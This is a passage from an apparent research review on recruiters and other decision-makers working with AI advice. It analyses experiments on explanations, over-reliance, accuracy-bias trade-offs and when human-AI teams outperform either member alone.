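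The data Microsoft released would allow a first test. Both models judged the same slates, so they must have made some of the same mistakes. In those cases, participants saw the same biography and the same wrong recommendation, and only the advice on the rest of the slate could differ. If participants accepted these shared mistakes equally often from both models, the difference in the table comes from which mistakes each model made. If they accepted more of them from the bag-of-words model, something about its advice on the whole slate made it more convincing.

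A new experiment could separate the explanations more cleanly by giving everyone the same recommendations and varying two other things:

- **The words.** Half the participants would see wrongly recommended biographies with the job-related words left in, and half would see versions with fewer of them.
- **Practice.** Half of each group would first study the model until they could predict its recommendations.

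Plausibility would be the better explanation if whether people accept mistakes depended on the words, and understanding would be the better one if it depended on practice. Adding a group that gets no advice would show how convincing the edited biographies are on their own.

It would also help to ask some participants to choose before they see the advice, as in the experiment with online workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025).

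### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

Schoeffer and colleagues came close to running the experiment needed to resolve the puzzle. They showed 600 participants the same AI recommendations but varied the reasons given, highlighting either gendered words or words related to the job. Each participant judged 14 biographies of professors and teachers, and the AI was right about eight of them.

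Someone who copied all the advice would have scored 57.1 percent. Participants averaged 59.5 percent without explanations, 58.0 percent with gendered words and 56.9 percent with job-related words. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Explanations did not help people pick out the six mistakes in the advice.

Participants who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overruled 52 percent of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest overruled 31 percent. But people who distrusted the AI rejected more of both its correct and its wrong advice, to about the same degree.

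This explains how gendered explanations could bring the error rates for men and women closer together without making people more accurate. Without explanations, participants misjudged 41.3 percent of the female professors as teachers but 21.9 percent of the male ones, a difference of about 19 points. With gendered words highlighted, the difference fell to 9.7 points, partly because participants recognised more of the women and partly because they misjudged more of the men.

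Participants who saw the job-related words corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about male teachers (p = 0.011). Sensible-looking words seem to make a wrong recommendation harder to reject, which fits the plausibility explanation.

The results also fit poorly with the idea that people follow a model because they understand it. Both kinds of explanation showed which words the AI used, yet participants overruled the AI more when those words were gendered (p = 0.005). The bag-of-words model in Peng and colleagues' experiment relied partly on "he" and "she", so participants would probably have trusted it less if they had understood it.

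*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* reports a similar failure in personnel selection. Participants failed to dismiss incorrect advice, and making the system's predictions more explainable did not help. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews the wider research and notes that explanations often fail to improve people's judgement of when to rely on AI, and that many studies find they make it worse.

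Bias may be especially hard to catch this way. People can correct an error only if it is detectable and they can detect it (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). A recruiter can check whether a candidate has the right licence, but a preference for men becomes visible only over many slates. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign monitoring of fairness between groups to longer-term oversight, which looks at results over days or weeks.

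### Written reasons from language models

Language models can explain their advice in fluent sentences. These explanations might be more useful than highlighted words, but they might also be more persuasive when the advice is wrong.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people acted as hiring managers and saw an AI's advice with no, brief or extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made them trust the AI more but use less of the knowledge that they had and the AI lacked. This is a drawback in recruitment, where a manager may know things about the team or the job that aren't in any document.

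In another experiment, described in Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, 228 experienced evaluators screened nearly 50 real submissions to an innovation challenge run through MIT Solve. They worked without AI, with a language model's pass-or-reject recommendation, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. Four human experts provided the right answers. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers' finding that recommendations without explanations improved decisions. With explanations, evaluators followed the advice more but did not make better decisions.

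Findings about innovation proposals may not apply to job candidates, and four experts can disagree with a fifth. Even so, an employer who asks an AI for written reasons because they seem safer than bare recommendations may be choosing the riskier option.

People may not read the reasons for AI advice at all. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants often chose not to find out why an AI rated one borrower as riskier than another. The explanation could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating, and participants who didn't look could follow the advice without having to think about that.

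### Better AI and less effort

Checking advice takes effort, and the effort seems less worthwhile when the adviser is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can therefore lead to worse decisions.

In his model, a recruiter can either rely on the AI or pay a cost C to check the candidate and find out the truth. If P is the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's advice, the recruiter checks only when

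C < P < 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.2. If the AI's advice is always 75 percent reliable, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. If it is always 85 percent reliable, checking isn't worth the effort, and the recruiter is wrong 15 percent of the time. The recruiter therefore makes more mistakes with the more reliable AI. But this example, like the model, assumes that checking always reveals the truth.

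Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability. The recruiters had to decide who was good enough at maths to interview, and could select as many people as they liked.

Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was about 75, about 85 or over 99 percent accurate, and their instructions gave its accuracy. They practiced on 12 applications, with feedback, before reviewing the 32 that counted. The table shows estimates for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, on a scale from 1 to 10.

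| AI's accuracy | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Score | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

Recruiters spent more time on each application with the 75 percent AI than with the 85 percent AI (p < 0.01), but they did not click on significantly more information, so the evidence of extra effort is mixed.

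The evidence that recruiters made better decisions with the weaker AI is weak. The share of correct decisions was nearly the same with both AIs (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better only on the score that includes confidence (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). Dell'Acqua credits the benefit of the weaker AI mainly to experienced recruiters, but the difference between their gain and that of other recruiters could easily be due to chance.

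The figure of 53 percent is also hard to explain. Someone who ignored a 75 percent accurate AI and was right 72 percent of the time would normally agree with it on about 61 percent of candidates. To agree on only 53 percent and still be right 75 percent of the time, recruiters would have had to reject about 95 percent of the AI's mistakes and 31 percent of its correct advice. Perhaps the mistakes were easy to spot, or the measure of following advice may not be simple agreement.

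Collins (2024) argues in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the 85 percent AI interfered too much rather than paying too little attention, since they would have done much better by copying it. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions told one group that the AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". Collins doubts that the groups' difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about their difference in time.

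He also quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with the good AI made worse decisions than those with no AI, but the table does not support it.

Effort can't easily explain the puzzle in Peng and colleagues' experiment, because participants never learned how accurate either model was. Dell'Acqua doesn't report whether the recruiters treated women and men differently. If recruiters do check an accurate AI less, any bias in its remaining mistakes would be more likely to affect their choices, though this is a prediction rather than a finding.

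### Judging before seeing the advice

An employer could also make recruiters judge the candidates before they see the AI's recommendations. The recruiters would then have their own opinions to compare with the advice, and the recommendations could not influence how they read the applications.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Changing the means of managerial work*, Langer, König and Busch (2020) had 122 participants complete five selection tasks. Participants received an automated ranking of the applicants before reading about them, after reading about them, or not at all. Those who received it afterwards were more satisfied with their decisions, and their confidence in their ability to select people grew faster. This could make recruiters more willing to accept getting the ranking after they read about the applicants, but people can be satisfied with a biased choice.

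Some evidence suggests that whether people make their own estimate before or after seeing a model affects how well they correct its mistakes. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate each apartment's price before they saw the model. Participants who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments had. Because this compares separate experiments, something else could have caused the improvement.

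A more radical option is to never show the advice to the person judging the candidate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, 2026) tested a rule in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides. In all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice. Berger's explanation is that people don't distinguish correct from incorrect advice well enough to benefit fully from seeing it.

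If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the rule is right with probability

h × a + [h × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a] × h.

With accuracy of 72 percent for the people and 85 percent for the AI, roughly the figures in Dell'Acqua's experiment, this comes to 86 percent. Recruiters who saw the advice in that experiment reached 74 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because candidates who are hard for one person to judge tend to be hard for everyone. The employer would also have to pay the second person to judge about a third of the candidates.

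Applied to a slate, the rule could approve five candidates for four places, so an employer would need a way to choose among them. The rule's effect on bias would depend on whether the people and the AI share the same biases. A biased AI recommendation would be adopted only if at least one of the two people independently agreed with it. But two recruiters who both preferred men could still outvote an unbiased AI.

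## Accuracy against bias in hybrid teams

In the 2022 experiment by Peng and colleagues, the more accurate of the two teams with a trained model was also the more biased. But the neural network on its own was, on average, both more accurate and less biased than the bag-of-words model. Accuracy and bias rose together in the teams because people followed the bag-of-words model more often. Other evidence on whether accuracy conflicts with fairness is mixed. Removing gender and nationality from a model can make it less accurate, but some models do better than others on both accuracy and fairness.

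### How accuracy limits the gap

Suppose a slate has equal numbers of suitable women and men. The overall TPR, t, is then the average of the women's TPR and the men's. If the gender gap has size g, one group's TPR is t + g/2 and the other's is t − g/2. Neither can exceed 1, so when t is at least one half,

largest possible gap = 2(1 − t).

The gap could be as large as 0.8 at a TPR of 0.6 but no larger than 0.2 at a TPR of 0.9, and it must be zero at a TPR of 1.

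High overall accuracy protects a small group less than a large one. If a group makes up a share s of the suitable candidates and all the misses fall on that group, the gap in TPR between it and the other candidates is (1 − t)/s, where t is the overall TPR. For example, if four of 20 suitable candidates are women and a chooser misses two of the women but none of the men, the overall TPR is 0.9, but it is 0.5 for women and 1 for men.

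Accuracy and low bias can therefore conflict only when the average TPR is below 1. In the 2022 experiment, the limit on the gap was too loose to matter. The team with the bag-of-words model had an average TPR of 0.715, which allows a gap of up to 0.57, and its actual gaps were far smaller.

### Averages across the six tasks

The table below shows Peng and colleagues' published figures averaged over the six tasks. The mean absolute gap averages the size of each gap, regardless of direction, so favouring women in one task doesn't cancel out favouring men in another.

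| Chooser | TPR | Mean absolute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.575 | 0.052 |
| Person + network | 0.657 | 0.023 |
| Person + bag-of-words | 0.715 | 0.083 |
| Network alone | 0.852 | 0.063 |
| Bag-of-words alone | 0.828 | 0.100 |

Chance makes the mean absolute gap positive even for an unbiased chooser. With 200 slates per task, an unbiased team of this accuracy would score about 0.027, and the random picker scored 0.033. The team with the network scored 0.023, so its score is about as low as this experiment is likely to produce.

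The team with the bag-of-words model found nearly 6 more of every 100 suitable candidates than the team with the network, but its average gap was 6 percentage points larger. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, by the same rough approximation as for the single tasks). The drop in the average gap from 5.2 percentage points for people alone to 2.3 with the network is less certain (p ≈ 0.07).

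Peng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between high team accuracy and low team bias, and an employer would face one if these two teams were the only options. But the network alone had a higher TPR and a smaller average gap than the team with the bag-of-words model, so the employer could have improved on that team in both respects by using the network without a person.

Including a person lowered the average TPR by about 20 points with the network and 11 with the bag-of-words model.

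### Predicting a team's gap from its members

A team's gap could simply be a blend of the person's gap and the model's. Suppose people adopt the model's choice for a share w of the biographies and otherwise choose as they would have alone. Then

team TPR = (1 − w) × person's TPR + w × model's TPR,

which can be solved for the weight on the advice:

w = (team TPR − person's TPR) / (model's TPR − person's TPR).

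Blending the two gaps with the same weight, w, gives the team's predicted gap. For surgeons with the bag-of-words model, w is (0.74 − 0.61) / (0.82 − 0.61), or 0.62. The predicted gap is 0.38 × (−0.06) + 0.62 × (−0.16), or about −0.12, and the observed gap was −0.16. With the network, w is 0.25 and the predicted gap is −0.06, while the observed gap was −0.03.

Peng and colleagues based part of their case on this contrast between the two models. The same calculation for all six tasks gives these results:

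| Task | Weight, network | Predicted gap | Observed gap | Weight, bag-of-words | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.56 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Paralegal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Physician | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Surgeon | 0.25 | −0.06 | −0.03 | 0.62 | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Professor | 0.42 | −0.01 | −0.03 | 0.57 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
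| Teacher | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The difference between a predicted and an observed gap has a standard error of about 0.04, so it would have to exceed roughly 0.08 to be significant. Both differences for surgeons are well below that. Even the largest difference in the table, for paralegals with the network, has a p-value of about 0.11. Taken together, the twelve differences are no larger than chance would produce.

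A simple blend is therefore enough to explain the results, but it doesn't rule out other effects. If the network reduced the gap in one task by 0.05 more than the blend predicts, a test of this size would miss the difference almost four times out of five.

The blend also correctly predicts how often people accepted the models' mistakes, regardless of gender, at about 62 percent for the network and 76 percent for the bag-of-words model. People seem to have followed a fairly constant share of each model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

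People do something similar with numerical advice. In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm didn't. This raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. In a later experiment, steering people to adjust the algorithm's prediction only for what they alone knew, instead of averaging, cut the error by 34 percent.

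If the blend is right, the trade-off between the two teams was avoidable. If people had given the network the same weight as they gave the bag-of-words model, about 0.56, the team would have had a TPR of about 0.73 and a mean absolute gap of about 0.05, both better than those of the team with the bag-of-words model. The employer would then need to get people to follow the better model, which is hard if they can't tell which one it is.

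### When a team can beat both its members

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that a team that gives advice a constant weight can't be more accurate than its better member. Their model divides cases into kinds and assumes that the team's error on each kind lies between the person's and the algorithm's. With a constant weight, the team's overall error is an average of the two members' overall errors, so it also lies between them. For the team to beat both, the person and the algorithm must be good at different kinds of cases, and the person must rely on the algorithm more where it is stronger.

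In the example, doctors grade the severity of a disease in two equally common kinds of patient. The numbers are average errors, measured in grades.

| Patients | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the doctor | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second kind | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The team performs better on average than either the doctor or the algorithm. It also performs almost equally well on the two kinds of patient, which neither the doctor nor the algorithm does alone. If the two kinds were women and men, this would support pairing a recruiter with a model that has the opposite weakness.

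But the doctor alone did better for patients of the second kind, with an average error of 0.35. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any team that is more accurate overall than both the person and the algorithm must be less accurate than the person alone for some group of cases. If the team improved on the person for every group, the algorithm would have to be better than the person for every group too, and then copying the algorithm would be at least as accurate as any team. The group that does worse could be defined by gender or race, but need not be.

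A team can be more accurate than both of its members and still have a larger difference between groups. In another of their examples, the team has the lowest average error, but the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups is about 0.84 for the team, compared with 0.80 for the person and 0.83 for the algorithm. The increase is tiny, but it shows that auditing each member separately doesn't guarantee that the team's difference will be no larger than theirs.

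### How often teams do beat both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, corrected for small samples, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In tasks where people chose between fixed options, as recruiters do, the shortfall was 0.27.

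The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The team outperformed both by 0.46 on average when the person was better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One experiment in the collection illustrates this with two tasks in which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
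| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The participants who picked surgeons and paralegals from biographies were more like the people judging hotel reviews, since they were much less accurate than their models. Recruiters who know an occupation well could be more like the bird experts. But if current models outperform these recruiters too, the average result gives little reason to expect that recruiters working with a model will beat the model alone.

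*AutoAnalysis*, a newer meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI, such as language models. The team had AI agents find the studies and extract the results, and by October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.53, close to the earlier figure. In the 171 results that could also be compared with the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Without eight outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20, which was still significant.

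Fewer than one in ten of the results could be used for that second comparison, and those experiments may be unusual. Teams came closer to beating both members when the person and the AI did different parts of the task (p = 0.031). In the new analysis, but not the 2024 one, explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory and did not correct for the number they made.

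Some human-AI teams outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with advice from a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of the person and the AI. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001). Both the person alone and the language model alone already had recommendations from a conventional stock-control algorithm, so the gain came from combining a person's judgement with two kinds of software.

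Both meta-analyses measure performance, and a team that performs worse than its model may still be less biased. The team with the neural network had a smaller average gap than either the person or the network alone, although its true positive rate was nearly 20 points below the network's.

### The cost of leaving out gender and nationality

Gaudeul and colleagues first tried to build their "fair" AI with a toolkit of methods for correcting bias, but couldn't get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they left both out. The AI predicted whether an applicant would score in the top 30 percent on the adding task (for hiring) or the repayment game (for lending).

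| Task | Accuracy with gender and nationality | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 91.3% | 84.5% |
| Lending | 91.7% | 84.5% |

In hiring, removing the two attributes raised the share of wrong predictions from 8.7 to 15.5 percent, or about 36 more mistakes among the 528 applicants. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would be right about 70 percent of the time, so the model lost roughly a third of its accuracy advantage over that baseline.

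The true difference in accuracy between the two models could be larger or smaller. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, in which a model repeatedly trains on four fifths of the applicants and makes predictions for the rest. They had no separate group of applicants for a final test, and they warn that the models may be less accurate on new people. One model might lose more accuracy than the other.

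The loss of a few points of accuracy hardly affected the professionals who used the AI, because they mostly ignored its advice. As a result, those with an AI earned no more than those without one, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. The AIs had learned from these same applicants, which may exaggerate that potential gain.

Removing an attribute is also a crude way to reduce bias. The "fair" AI still used income, for example, which can differ between women and men for reasons unrelated to how fast they add.

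### Models that do better on both

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues argue that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared its Match Score model with nine language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs. None of the models saw the candidates' names.

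The table shows Match Score and four of the language models. Accuracy is the probability that a model gives a successful candidate a higher score than an unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The other columns show the lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's, counting everyone at or above the model's median score as selected.

| Model | Accuracy | Race ratio | Gender ratio |
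|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.933 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.873 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.919 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.850 |

Match Score was the most accurate model and had the most even selection rates by race, although GPT-4o's rates were more even by gender. The more accurate of two models can therefore also be the fairer one, as with the neural network and the bag-of-words model.

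This test is weaker evidence that Match Score is better at finding good employees. A candidate counted as successful if the employer gave them an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If employers could see the Match Score when they made those decisions, the model was partly predicting the effect of its own scores. The company was also testing its own product, and the language models it used for comparison are now old.

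### Advice that is safe to follow selectively

Selective adherence can make a team more biased even when the model has no gap between groups. In *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2023) ask what kind of advice would prevent this. They measure fairness by the difference in true positive rate between groups, as in the gender gap.

Suppose a recruiter finds 60 percent of the suitable women and 80 percent of the suitable men, and a model finds 90 percent of each. If the recruiter follows the model's advice only for men, the team finds 60 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men. This widens the gap from 20 points to 30, even though the model alone would have no gap.

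A model that finds 80 percent of each group would be safe with this recruiter. Whichever recommendations the recruiter follows, the women's rate ends up between 60 and 80 percent and the men's stays at 80. But the team's TPR can't rise above 0.8, whereas it could have reached 0.9 with the first model if the recruiter had followed the advice equally for women and men.

Ge and colleagues prove more generally that, for every type of candidate, safe advice must be at least as favourable as the person to the group the person disadvantages, and no more favourable than the person to the other group. The advice may have a gap, as long as it is no larger than the person's. If the person has no gap, the only safe advice repeats the person's own choices. They also show that advice with no gap sometimes can't be both safe to follow selectively and at least as accurate as the person, so an employer who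 insists on a model with no gap may have to give up one of the other two properties.

They tested the idea on criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges began to see risk scores for some defendants in 2002. A defendant counted as suitable for a reduced sentence if they did not reoffend within three years, and the groups were Black and White defendants. The researchers estimated how each of 170 judges decided without the score and when each followed it, then simulated other kinds of advice.

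With the most accurate advice, 54 percent of judges became less fair. With the most accurate advice that had no gap of its own, 14 percent became less fair and 27 percent became less accurate. Safe advice improved accuracy and fairness for almost every judge, and only two became very slightly less fair.

The gains in accuracy depend on the assumption that judges would follow new advice the way they followed the old score. The protection against a wider gap doesn't depend on that assumption, but it requires good estimates of each judge's unaided decisions. If those estimates are off by up to 2 percentage points, the gap could still grow by up to 8 points. Few employers have enough records of a single recruiter's unaided choices to make good estimates. The method also needs to know each candidate's group, and Peng and colleagues point out that anti-discrimination law forbids models to use such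 attributes in their predictions, even to reduce bias.

### What the models were accurate about

None of these studies measured job performance. In the 2022 experiment, an accurate choice was a correct guess at someone's current occupation. In Gaudeul and colleagues' study, it meant choosing a job applicant who scored highly on five minutes of sums, and in Anzenberg and colleagues' study, it meant choosing a candidate whom an employer had already favoured.

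If the standard for who is suitable is biased, reducing bias can appear to lower accuracy when it doesn't. Suppose 100 women and 100 men would all do a job well, but a manager gives good ratings to only 70 of the women and 90 of the men. Judged by those ratings, a model that recommends exactly the people with good ratings has a TPR of 1 and no gender gap. If the model also recommended the other 30 women, they would be counted as mistakes, even though they would all have done the job well.
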